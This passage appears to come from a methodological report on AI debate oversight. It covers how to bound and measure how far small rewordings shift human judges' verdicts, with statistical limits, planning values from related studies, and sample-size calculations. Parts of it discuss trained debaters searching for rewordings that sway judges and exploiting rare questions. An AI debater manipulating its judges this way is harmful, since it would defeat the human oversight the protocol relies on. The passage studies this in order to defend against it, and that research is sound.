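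For the Inception-v3 network, one attack also succeeded inside the distance that CLEVER had estimated to be safe on up to 25% of images, although Weng and colleagues report that the margin was fairly small. The reverse Weibull distribution had fitted the batch maxima well in nearly every case, so a good fit didn't guarantee a correct end point. Any method of this kind would fail on a function that is almost flat apart from a few narrow cliffs, because the samples would miss the cliffs. A judge's verdicts could follow such a function if the judge reacts strongly to one loaded phrase.

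Human judges have no gradient to calculate, so an experimenter using this method would have to use slopes between pairs of texts, as Wood and Zhang did. At 400 verdicts per version, 512,000 edits would need about 410 million verdicts. The end point also can't lie below the largest slope in the data, so in the example with no true effect it would be at least as inflated as that slope.

These estimators do not give a dependable upper limit for edits that nobody has tested. Studies of human judges can still support narrower claims.

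### A limit for the tested edits

If the stated set contains only the edits in the experiment, every edit has been tested and ordinary confidence intervals are enough. With 400 independent verdicts per version and verdict probabilities near one half, each estimated shift has a standard error of 0.035. A 95% interval for a single shift is the estimate plus or minus 0.07.

For 100 edits, about five such intervals will miss the true shift. To make all 100 hold at once with 95% confidence, the analyst can divide the 5% error rate equally among them. Each interval then extends 3.48 standard errors, or about 12 percentage points, in each direction. An edit with an observed shift of 15 percentage points has an interval from 3 to 27 points.

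These intervals allow a separate statement about every edit. An analyst who needs only one upper limit for the whole set can use a smaller margin, adding 1.645 standard errors (here 0.058) to every observed absolute shift and reporting the largest total. This limit can be too low only if the experiment underestimates the largest true shift by more than 0.058, which happens at most 5% of the time. Errors in the estimates for other edits can only raise the limit. A lower limit on the steepest slope still requires the wider intervals, because the analyst selects edits whose shifts noise may have inflated.

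Dividing each total by the edit's size gives an upper limit on its slope:

| Words changed | Observed absolute shift | Upper limit on shift | Upper limit per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.016 |

For these three edits, L = 0.088 per word and the largest shift is at most 0.208. The limit on L comes from the one-word edit, whose true shift may well be zero. Studies should therefore also report the limit on the shift.

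Noise keeps both limits high even for perfectly stable judges. With 100 edits that have no effect, the largest observed shift will be about 0.10, so the study can rule out only shifts in verdict probability above about 0.16 for the tested edits. Lowering that bound to the earlier tolerance of 0.055 would take around 3,200 verdicts per version. If the same judges read many of the texts, the standard errors must also account for that.

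### A limit for all but a fraction of edits

Random sampling can support a claim about most untested edits, but not all of them. Suppose a researcher draws 300 edits at random from a stated source, each to a different argument, and none shifts the verdict probability by more than a chosen limit. If 1% of the edits in that source exceeded the limit, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The researcher can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of edits in that source exceed the limit.

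Jin and colleagues take the general rule from learning theory. To be confident with probability 1 − δ that at most a fraction ε of cases exceed the limit, the researcher needs

N ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

samples. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is 300. If a few sampled edits do exceed the limit, the claim weakens gradually. With three in 300, the upper limit on the share is about 2.6%.

Jin and colleagues conclude from this rule that their estimate of the Lipschitz constant will be close to the true one, given enough data. The rule doesn't support that conclusion, because it limits how many cases exceed the estimate but not by how much. One edit in 200 could reverse every verdict, and 300 samples might easily contain no such edit.

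The 1% figure also holds only if the researcher can tell without error whether an edit exceeds the limit. With 400 verdicts per version and a limit of 0.10, an edit with a true shift of 0.12 appears to be within the limit 29% of the time. A stricter test passes an edit only if its observed absolute shift plus 0.058 is below the limit. An edit that truly exceeds the limit then passes at most 5% of the time, so if all 300 edits pass, the upper bound on the share rises only to 1.05%.

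The drawback is that harmless edits may fail. With a limit of 0.10, an edit passes only if its observed shift is below 0.042, and about 24% of edits with no effect would fail. With a limit of 0.20, the threshold rises to 0.142, and the chance that any of 300 harmless edits fails is only 2%. An experiment of this size can therefore support a claim about shifts of 0.20, but a claim about shifts of 0.10 needs more verdicts. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the share of excessive shifts from a hierarchical model, but this requires assuming a shape for the distribution of shifts.

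The draws also have to be independent. If the 300 edits come from only ten arguments, and any rewording changes the verdict on some arguments but not on others, the effective sample size is ten. With no verdict changes in a sample of ten, the upper limit is 26%.

The 1% figure is less reassuring when a debater has more edits to choose from. Among 10,000 possible rewordings, up to 100 could exceed the limit. A debater who tried rewordings at random and could see the judge's reaction would have up to a 63% chance of finding one within 100 attempts.

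### A limit from a fitted model

A model can cover untested edits by assuming that they follow the same distribution as the tested ones. This resembles the analytical approach in engineering, but uses a fitted curve instead of a known formula. In a logistic model, a change of η in log-odds changes a probability by at most |η|/4, whatever the starting probability.

Suppose the estimated coefficient is 0.05 per word, with a standard error of 0.01. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.066, which gives L = 0.017 per word. This bounds the average effect of edits, but a debater will choose edits with larger effects than average.

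The hierarchical model estimates the missing variation. In the earlier example, five-word edits changed the log-odds by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.36, ignoring differences between judges. In 99% of cases the change is smaller than 1.09, so the shift in probability is smaller than 1.09/4, or 0.27.

The same calculation gives 0.20 for one-word edits, nearly four times the per-word limit for five-word edits, because the deviation of individual edits doesn't shrink with their size in this model. A separate limit for each size, or a curved bound of the kind Calliess uses, describes such judges better than a single L.

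These figures are calculated as if the estimated parameters were exact. To include their uncertainty, the analyst repeats the calculation for every posterior draw and reports the 95th percentile of the results.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that deviations are normally distributed. In the earlier population, only one edit in ten has any effect, adding 1.0 to the log-odds. The normal model puts 99% of shifts below 0.20, but the effective edits move an evenly contested argument from 0.50 to 0.73, a shift of 0.23. As a result, 10% of edits exceed the limit instead of 1%.

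A random sample can expose this. Out of 300 new edits, the model predicts about three beyond its limit, but this population would produce about 30. Analysts should make that comparison with edits they didn't use to fit the model, after allowing for noise in the observed shifts. Without this check, they should apply the limit only to the kinds and sizes of edit in the experiment.

### Fresh verdicts on the worst edits

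A study's readers will look at the edits with the largest estimated shifts, which are also the estimates that noise is most likely to have inflated. Suppose true shifts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.035. Among 100 edits, the largest estimated shift in either direction averages 0.17 in size, but that edit's true shift averages only 0.11.

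Researchers should therefore collect fresh verdicts on the worst edits they find and estimate the shifts from those verdicts alone. They must also collect fresh verdicts on the original texts, because if an original happened to get an unusually low share of yes verdicts the first time, every edit to it will appear to shift verdicts upward more than it does. New judges are preferable, since the first group may remember the arguments.

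For example, the researcher could take the ten edits with the largest observed shifts and collect 1,600 new verdicts on each version. Simultaneous 95% intervals for the ten shifts would then be about plus or minus 0.05. If an edit showed a shift of 0.19 in the original data and 0.13 in the new verdicts, the study should report 0.13. It can also state that the largest shift in the set is at least 0.08, the lower end of that edit's interval.

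The retest makes the lower limit on the judge's sensitivity trustworthy. It does not change the upper limit for the other 90 edits, because their estimates still come from the original verdicts. A researcher who then combines or refines the worst edits needs fresh verdicts for each new selection.

### Random edits and edits a debater would choose

A claim about all but 1% of edits depends on where the edits came from. In UK AISI's post on human error, Geoffrey Irving distinguishes two distributions of questions. A *natural distribution* might consist of the questions people normally receive, while the *induced distribution* consists of the questions that reach the human judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on strange questions that are very rare in the natural distribution, so a low error rate on natural questions would not make a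 debate safe.

Edits raise the same problem. Suppose 1% of a language model's ordinary paraphrases exceed the limit, and training rewards a debater for moving the judge. If training makes no paraphrase more than 20 times as likely as before, at most 20% of the debater's paraphrases exceed the limit. Without that restriction, all of them might exceed it.

Irving's post also sketches a protocol that tolerates some errors. One debater may rewrite the human answers to up to a fraction ε of the possible questions, so the opponent can win only with an argument that survives any such rewriting. A limit on the judge's sensitivity that holds for all but a fraction of edits has the form this protocol requires, so an experiment could help to set ε.

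A commenter on the post objects that no experiment can verify ε when nobody knows the right answers. Measuring shifts partly avoids this problem, because the researcher compares each edited text with its original and doesn't need to know the right answers. But judges whose verdicts never shift can still be wrong, so finding that large shifts are rare doesn't establish that errors are rare.

Another objection in the comments is harder to answer. The questions that matter to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the debater could use the whole allowance on them. Similarly, a source could have only 1% of its paraphrases over the limit even if most paraphrases of the disputed argument exceed it. Reporting results separately for each argument would reveal this for the arguments in the study, but not for a new one.

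The direct solution is to sample from the induced distribution. Irving notes that researchers can always observe it in the behaviour of trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. If a researcher draws 300 edits at random from a trained debater's arguments and none exceeds the limit, the 1% claim applies to that debater.

A deliberate search for damaging edits can show that some edits exceed the limit, but not how common they are. A researcher might have a language model propose thousands of rewordings, rank them with an AI judge, and show people the top 50. If six of the 50 exceed the limit on fresh verdicts, the steepest slope is at least as high as the slopes of those six. That 12% rate describes the search procedure and should not be pooled with results from random edits. If none exceeds the limit, the search may have been too weak, especially if the AI judge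 reacts to different wording than people do.

For instance, a study can report both that at most 1% of ordinary paraphrases shift the verdict probability by more than 0.20 and that a search of 5,000 rewordings found one that shifts it by at least 0.30. Further training changes the edits a debater makes, so researchers have to repeat the sampling whenever they update the debater.

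## What related experiments suggest about the size of shifts

No published study appears to have modeled how human debate verdicts shift with the size of an edit. Anyone planning such an experiment has to borrow numbers from other work, such as studies of AI-rewritten paragraphs, human-judged debates, and small edits shown to automated judges. The values in this section are placeholders until researchers have results from a pilot study.

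### Rewritten paragraphs and human readers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest human evidence on rewording. In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions drawn from a pool of 100. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points, or from an agreement rating alone, and the writer could edit the result. A separate panel of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. They gave 2.9 million ratings, with about ten readers per paragraph.

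Readers scored 20 attributes on scales from 0 to 100. The absolute effect averaged 6.0 points when researchers asked the model to "improve" a full paragraph, 4.8 when they asked it to "rewrite" one, and about 10 when the model had only bullet points or a rating to work from. Of the human evidence, this comes closest to a dose-response result, but a model with less input also had less of the writer's reasoning to preserve.

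These are changes in ratings, so applying them to verdicts requires a conversion. Across all conditions, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident. The confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 24.1 for human text and 20.5 for AI-assisted text. If a reader says yes whenever the rating is above the average for human text, and ratings are normally distributed, the share of yes answers rises from 50% to 65%. With a standard deviation of 24, the smaller effects of 4.8 and 6.0 points convert to shifts of 8 and 10 percentage points.

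Those averages don't show how much the effect varied between paragraphs, because upward and downward effects on the same attribute cancel before the absolute value is taken. Writers whose own paragraph put them at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. If the effect changes linearly with the starting rating, and those ratings are normally distributed, that gap implies that the effect has a standard deviation of about 6 rating points, or 10 percentage points after conversion. Some of the gap could be regression to the mean, since a paragraph that got low ratings by chance will seem to improve after any rewrite. The ten ratings per version are enough to check this with the noise correction described earlier.

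In a follow-up with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues told the model to preserve the writer's stance, but this did not significantly reduce its tendency to make that stance look more extreme. Writers were also a weak check on the AI text, since they edited it only 23% of the time in the main study. An experimenter who asks a language model for meaning-preserving edits therefore needs independent readers to compare the versions, even if the original author has approved the new one.

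### How far a whole debate moves a judge

Human debate experiments measure the effect of a complete debate, which gives a sense of scale for edits to parts of one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges on questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is correct half the time. In 91% of debates, judges initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, so debates of about 1,000 words raised their accuracy by about 34 points from near chance.

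More recent experiments with AI debaters found smaller gains. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in at most 600 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of 16 points, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each person judged only one case, so judge variance cannot be estimated from the data.

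The 16-point difference comes from comparing a debate with no debate. Dividing it by 600 words gives about 0.3 points per ten words, but that figure can't be used to predict how much verdicts shift when someone replaces ten words in an argument the judge would have read anyway.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) followed 68 judges over several sessions, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose by only 7 points, from 63.2% to 70.1%, though judges changed their answers in about 26% of debates. Among judges with mainstream views, answers went from wrong to right in 15.5% of debates and from right to wrong in 8.6%, so most of these changes cancelled out.

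The consultancies in that study come closer to an edit experiment, because the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Judges answered, questioned the consultant over three rounds, and answered again. They switched in 14% of the 225 sessions where the consultant supported their first answer and in 60% of the 223 where the consultant opposed it. Reversing the side that an argument defends changed the chance of a switch by 46 percentage points. An edit of a few words that preserves the meaning should have a much smaller effect, so a planning value near 46 points would be implausible.

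The 14% is also a rough guide to how often judges change their minds without any opposing argument. It is close to the 17% disagreement on repeated strings in the lexical decision experiment described earlier. But memory of the first answer could have lowered the 14%, and consultants who defended an answer badly could have raised it.

The two groups of judges in Rahman and colleagues' study give a crude estimate of how much judges differ. When the consultant argued against an answer that was initially correct, judges with mainstream views kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptical judges kept it 60.9% of the time. The gap is 0.87 in log-odds, so with half the judges in each group the standard deviation is about 0.43. That gap was unusually large; after debates, the groups' accuracy differed by only two points. But the standard deviation leaves out variation within each group, so it is better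 used as a low value than a typical one.

### Small edits and automated judges

Experiments on software can test thousands of edits, and some control edit size more carefully than any of the human studies. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made two altered versions of each of 4,200 French multiple-choice questions by dropping apostrophes or accents or by adding keyboard typos. The low-intensity version changed 2.5% of words for apostrophes and 5% for accents and typos. The high-intensity version kept those edits and added about as many again, which is the nested design recommended earlier for separating size from type. Two AI models screened every question, and three human reviewers checked a random sample of 210.

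Six open models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, then answered 3,360 of the questions:

| Measure | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0.2 to 0.8 points | 0.6 to 1.8 points |
| Fall in the probability given to the correct answer | 0.6 to 0.9 points | 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| Share of answers that changed | 3.2% to 7.7% | 4.5% to 11.5% |

As with the human debates, many changes cancelled out. At high intensity, the model Qwen3-8B changed 5.9% of its answers. Of all answers, 3.4% went from right to wrong, 1.6% went from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The scoring involved no random sampling, so hardly any of these changes would have occurred with a null edit.

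Doubling the number of edited words multiplied the share of changed answers by 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the model. A model changes its answer when an edit outweighs the gap between its top two options. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of changed answers is proportional to the typical strength of an edit, which would then grow with edit size to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. The spread model in the section on dose-response curves predicts an exponent of 0.5 when each changed word has a small, independent effect. Two intensities are too few to confirm the pattern, but the result gives a planner some reason to start from γ = 0.5.

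The answers that changed were mostly to questions that had been difficult for the model. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers by the original gap between the top two options, and the quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that became wrong. This supports the earlier advice to report each argument's starting probability.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, studied longer edits. They used two models that predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether a machine learning conference will accept a paper. A language model rewrote single paragraphs to read more convincingly without changing the facts, and 3,323 rewrites from 199 papers passed automated checks. The average absolute change in score was between 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the average signed change was close to zero.

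Some of those small changes had causes other than wording. In a subset of 60 papers, rewrites moved the two scores by 1.4 and 0.9 points, and adding a single space between two sentences moved them by another 0.8 and 0.5. Running the models at lower numerical precision inflated the measured changes, mostly through rounding error. Choosing the best of five rewrites for each paper, with full access to the predictor's scores, gained only 1.8 and 1.3 points over a random choice.

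The change in a paragraph's length correlated only weakly with the absolute change in its score. The correlation was 0.18 for one predictor and 0.15 for the other, which corresponds to about 3% and 2% of the variation. Length is a poor measure of edit size, though, because a rewrite that replaced every word but kept the same number of characters would count as zero.

Yang and Wang tested whether the predictors responded to missing evidence by deleting the paragraphs that reported one experimental result. As a control, they made a *sham* edit to another copy of the paper, deleting a similar length of background text that contained no results. Across the 93 papers with both versions, they detected no difference between the effects of the two deletions. One of the researchers then audited 20 of the evidence deletions without seeing the scores and judged six invalid (30%, 95% interval 12% to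 54%). All six had left the paper incoherent, for example with an empty heading or a connective that no longer referred to anything, and two had also removed more than one result. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of losing evidence with the effect of incoherent text.

Sham edits would be just as useful in a debate experiment. If independent readers checked the deletions first, these edits could show whether judges react to a missing reason or only to a shorter argument. All 20 ordinary rewrites in the audit were valid, but a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate of up to 14%. Longer edits were harder to get right. In a pilot, the language model rewrote 28 whole papers, and every rewrite failed the checks because it changed a hedge, a claim of novelty or the distinction between intended and finished work.

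### Why these values may not carry over to people

Automated judges disagree about edits even when they agree about whole texts. Yang and Wang's two predictors started from the same base model, and their rankings of the original papers had a correlation of 0.60. Their correlation on which rewrites raised a paper's score was only 0.05. Giving one predictor the other's instructions barely changed its ranking of papers (correlation 0.99) but did change its ranking of edits (0.54). If two such similar models rank edits so differently, neither is likely to predict which edits will sway a person.

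Software's scores can also shift a lot after edits that a human judge would probably ignore, such as an extra space, and shift little after edits that people would notice at once. When Yang and Wang shuffled the words within 12 paragraphs of a paper, which would make most people give up on it, one predictor's score fell by about 9 points and the other's by only about 1.

The debates in Carro and colleagues' study allow a more direct comparison, because people and models judged material from the same set. Debate raised human accuracy by 16 points. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The models were more accurate than people before the debate, so they had less room to improve, but that does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell.

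One paragraph is a small part of a research paper, so rewriting it may move a score less than rewriting the same number of words in a 100-word debate speech. This suggests that the software values are too low for debates. But the French edits were misspellings, which fluent readers often correct without effort, so people might react to them even less than the models did.

### Planning values

The table below combines these results into low, middle and high values for edits that reword anything from a few words to a paragraph. The mean shift is signed, and the spread is the standard deviation of true shifts between edits. Both are in units of verdict probability. For judges, the table gives the standard deviation of their intercepts in log-odds, with the variance in brackets. The table has no row for the slope because none of the human studies varied the size of an edit while keeping its type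 the same.

The low value for spread, 1.3 to 1.8 points, is Yang and Wang's 1.0 to 1.4 points divided by 0.80, the ratio given earlier for shifts that are normally distributed around zero.

| Quantity | Level | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Low | 0.00 | Average signed change over paragraph rewrites, Yang and Wang | Measured on software |
| Mean shift | Middle | 0.02 | Largest fall in the probability of the correct answer, Yu and colleagues, rounded up | Measured on software |
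| Mean shift | High | 0.10 | Paragraphs "improved" by AI, Röttger and colleagues | Ratings measured on people, conversion assumed |
| Spread between edits | Low | 0.015 | Mean absolute change over paragraph rewrites, Yang and Wang | Measured on software, normal shape assumed |
| Spread between edits | Middle | 0.04 | Geometric mean of the low and high values | Assumed |
| Spread between edits | High | 0.10 | Unconfident against confident writers, Röttger and colleagues | Ratings measured on people, conversion assumed |
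| Judge SD (variance) | Low | 0.4 (0.16) | Mainstream against sceptical judges, Rahman and colleagues | Measured on people, variation within groups left out |
| Judge SD (variance) | Middle | 0.7 (0.49) | Median of the HalfNormal(1) prior suggested earlier | Assumed |
| Judge SD (variance) | High | 1.5 (2.25) | Value used earlier to compare one judge with the population | Assumed |

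## Power and sample size

The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect and a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Power depends on the assumed effect, so sample size calculations start from the planning values in the previous section. The formulas below use normal approximations, which work well with hundreds of verdicts but not with a handful.

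### Independent verdicts

In the simplest experiment, every verdict on one argument comes from a different judge, and each judge reads one version. If p is the verdict probability for the original and q is that for the edited version, the number of verdicts needed on each version is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

The 1.960 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. For a change from 50% to 60%, the bracketed term is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, so n = 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, which rounds up to 385.

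| Original | Edited version | Verdicts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 52% | about 9,800 |
| 90% | 92% | about 3,210 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the sample. Detecting a shift of 2 points, the middle planning value, takes 19,600 verdicts on a single evenly contested argument. At four minutes per reading, that is about 1,300 hours of judges' time. Some software gives slightly different numbers because it pools the two probabilities when it calculates the 5% threshold. The pooled formula in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) gives 388 instead of 385 for the first row.

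The last row needs only a third as many verdicts as the row above it because verdicts vary less when nearly everyone agrees. This saving applies to a fixed shift in probability. If an edit instead adds a fixed 0.4 to the log-odds, detecting it takes about 395 verdicts per version at a starting probability of 50% and about 2,490 at 95%, where the edit moves the probability much less. A researcher who expects edits to act on log-odds should therefore choose contested arguments.

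### Arguments, judges and repeats

To estimate the average shift over a class of arguments, the researcher has to sample many of them, and the shifts differ. Suppose the true shifts have a mean μ of 2 points and a standard deviation σ of 8 points, with one edit per argument and all originals at 50%. With m verdicts per version, the number of arguments needed is

N = 7.85 · (σ² + w/m) / μ²,

where w is the average of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), about 0.493 here. As m grows, w/m disappears and N approaches 7.85 × (0.08/0.02)², or 126. No number of judges can bring the study below 126 arguments. If σ were 4 points, the middle planning value, the minimum would be 32.

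With a realistic number of verdicts per version, the study needs more arguments than that. At 100 verdicts per version, it needs 223 arguments and 44,600 verdicts in total. At 20 per version, it needs 610 arguments but only 24,400 verdicts, and at one per version, 9,800 arguments and 19,600 verdicts. The total number of verdicts is therefore smallest when each argument is read as few times as possible.

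Arguments also cost money, since someone has to write each edit and independent readers have to check it. List and colleagues give a formula for the best number of observations per group when each new group has a fixed cost. Adapted to edits, it is

m = √( (w/σ²) · A/(2V) ),

where A is the cost of preparing one argument with its edit and V is the cost of one verdict. If preparing an argument costs 20 times as much as a verdict, m is about 28, and the study needs 472 arguments. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so a researcher with less money should keep m at 28 and use fewer arguments.

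Tests of language models have the same two sources of variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking the model each question twice cuts the variance of its average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

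The required sample also depends on how versions are assigned to judges. With judge intercepts at the middle planning value of 0.7 log-odds, two verdicts by one judge on different evenly contested arguments have a correlation ρ of about 0.10. If each judge reads 12 arguments, all of them originals or all of them edited, List and colleagues' formula multiplies the required sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × ρ, or 2.1, which raises it from 385 verdicts per version to about 810. If each judge instead reads six originals and six edited versions of other arguments, a lenient judge raises both acceptance rates equally and does not affect the difference between them. The requirement then falls to about 350 verdicts per version, provided edits affect all judges alike. There is rarely a reason not to mix versions within each judge's set, since it takes no extra work.

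Repeated readings by the same judge are a poor use of verdicts unless the study is about individual judges. In the earlier example with judges A and B, stable differences between judges had a variance of 0.065 and occasion noise had a variance of 0.18. With these variances, 200 judges who each read the text twice give 400 verdicts but estimate a verdict probability only as precisely as 316 judges who each read it once.

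When one expert will decide every question in a debate, all the verdicts must come from that expert, who will not read the same argument 770 times. The researcher can still estimate the expert's average shift by randomly choosing which arguments to show in their original form and which to show edited. The estimate of the expert's reaction to any single edit will remain very uncertain.

Researchers often plan a sample size using a standard error from an earlier study, which is risky if that study ignored some source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A sample size based on one of these standard errors would be too small by a factor of 2.8 to 6.3.

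### Looking for shifts in both directions

For neutral rewordings the mean shift may be zero, and the researcher wants to detect the spread of shifts around it. The test statistic is the bias-corrected squared shift, averaged over edits. Let s² be the noise variance of one observed difference, which is 0.5/m when verdict probabilities are near one half, and let τ be the true spread, here in units of probability. Only a positive spread is possible, so a one-sided 5% test is appropriate. The number of edits needed, each made to a different argument, is approximately

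N = 2 · [1.645 · s² + 0.842 · (s² + τ²)]² / τ⁴.

With τ = 0.05 and 20 verdicts per version, s² is 0.025 and N is about 1,320, for a total of 52,900 verdicts. With 100 verdicts per version, s² falls to 0.005 and N to about 68, for a total of 13,600. Collecting five times as many verdicts on each version therefore reduces the total to roughly a quarter.

The next table puts the two aims side by side.

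| Verdicts per version | Arguments to detect a mean of 2 points (spread 8) | Total verdicts | Edits to detect a spread of 5 points | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,062 | 20,600 | about 20,100 | about 201,000 |
| 20 | 610 | 24,400 | about 1,320 | about 52,900 |
| 100 | 223 | 44,600 | about 68 | about 13,600 |

The best allocation of verdicts for estimating the average shift is the worst for estimating how much shifts vary between edits. When an analyst averages signed shifts, chance errors in different edits cancel, and a verdict on a new argument helps as much as another verdict on an old one. Estimating the variation involves squaring the shifts, which makes every error positive, so the errors no longer cancel. Collecting more verdicts per version (m) reduces the noise in each squared difference. While that noise is much larger than the true spread, doubling m cuts the number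 of edits needed to about a quarter.

The formula treats the average squared shift as normally distributed, although squared errors are skewed. If the observed differences are normal, an exact calculation with the chi-squared distribution gives 73 edits instead of 68, and about 1,350 instead of 1,320. The approximation gets worse as the number of edits shrinks. At 400 verdicts per version, the formula gives nine edits and the exact calculation ten. Ten edits might be enough to detect some spread, but they would provide very little information about the effects of other edits.

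Published advice on evaluation conflicts in the same way, and the two aims partly explain why. Miller describes adding questions as the simplest way to make an average score more precise. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach the opposite conclusion about human ratings. They fitted distributions to real rating datasets, simulated larger ones, and tested whether the better of two AI models matched people's ratings significantly more closely. For many measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few, and with a fixed total, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reliable results. Their main measure takes the absolute gap between model and human averages for each item before averaging over items, so noise inflates it just as it inflates an absolute shift.

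*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item. It resampled data that identified each rater across items, and found that accounting for differences between raters raised p-values and the budget needed for a significant result.

A researcher who wants to estimate both the mean and the spread can run one experiment with 223 arguments and 100 verdicts per version, for a total of 44,600 verdicts. Two separate experiments, with five and 100 verdicts per version, would need only 34,200 verdicts but about 2,130 arguments. The single experiment will usually be cheaper once the cost of writing and checking edits is included.

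### Which edit sizes to test

If the effect of edit size is linear, the variance of the estimated slope is the noise variance divided by n · var(d), where n is the number of verdicts and var(d) is the variance of the edit sizes. Doubling var(d) therefore improves precision as much as doubling the number of verdicts. var(d) is largest when half the verdicts are on unedited arguments and half are on the longest edits. For a range of 0 to 10 words, it is then 25. Spreading the verdicts evenly over 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 words lowers it to 12.5, so the same precision takes twice as many verdicts.

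List and colleagues apply this to a fundraising experiment with more than 50,000 households. The charity's letters offered to match each dollar donated with one, two or three dollars. If the experimenters had only wanted to estimate a straight-line effect, they could have dropped the middle offer and had the same precision with a third fewer households.

Verdicts at two sizes can't reveal a curve, however. McClelland (1997), in *Optimal Design in Psychological Research*, argues that designs with many levels and equal numbers at each are often inefficient for the question a psychologist wants to answer. List and colleagues report efficiencies, taken from McClelland's work, for dividing observations among the low end, the middle and the high end of a range:

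| Low, middle, high | Efficiency for a straight slope | Efficiency for a quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 100% | Cannot estimate it |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 50% | 100% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 89% |
| 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 75% | 75% |

An efficiency of 50% means that the design needs twice as many verdicts as the best one. The design in the last row suits someone who expects a roughly straight line but wants to check. These figures assume equal noise at every edit size, which is only approximately true because the variance of verdicts changes with their probability.

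An intermediate edit size is most useful where the rival curves are furthest apart, as the Brunswik Society (2022) points out for experiments on judgement, and this need not be the midpoint. For example, if a straight line meets the earlier Emax curve (maximum 0.8, ED50 of three words) at nine words, the gap between them is largest at three words, where the curve gives 0.4 in log-odds and the line gives 0.2. Three-word edits would not separate that Emax curve from the earlier Hill curve with the same ED50, since both give 0.4 there, but at one word the Emax curve gives 0.20 and the Hill curve 0.03. An experiment meant to tell all three shapes apart could therefore use originals and edits of one, three and nine words.

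Long edits are even more useful for detecting a spread in shifts. If shifts from nine-word edits have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the spread grows with the square root of edit size, shifts from one-word edits have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. At 100 verdicts per version, detecting the spread takes about 68 nine-word edits or 4,160 one-word edits. A first experiment on whether rewording matters should use the longest edits that independent readers still accept as preserving the meaning.

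### Simulating the whole experiment

The formulas above handle one or two sources of variation at a time. For the hierarchical model, with its judges, arguments and edits, simulation is more reliable:

1. Build a table with one row for each planned verdict, listing the judge, the argument, the version and the edit size. Assign versions to judges exactly as in the real experiment.
2. Choose a value for every parameter: the average log-odds, the slope, and the standard deviations for judges, arguments and edits. Convert them to probabilities to check that they are plausible.
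3. Draw a random deviation for each judge, argument and edit. Calculate the probability of a yes in each row and draw a verdict with that probability.
4. Delete some rows at random to imitate judges who drop out and edits that readers reject.
5. Fit the planned model and calculate the planned quantity. Record the estimate, its interval, whether it is significant and whether the software converged.
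6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power. With 1,000 runs and a true power of 80%, the simulated figure is within about 2.5 points of the truth 95% of the time.
7. Set the effect of interest to zero, keep all the other variation, and run everything again. The share of significant results should now be close to 5%.
8. Change the numbers of judges, arguments and verdicts per version, and repeat the whole exercise with the low and high planning values.

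Step 7 catches analyses that leave out a source of variation, such as the earlier one that ignored differences between ten arguments. Testing the code on a case with a known answer also helps. With every standard deviation set to zero and 385 verdicts per version, the power to detect a difference between 50% and 60% should be 80%.

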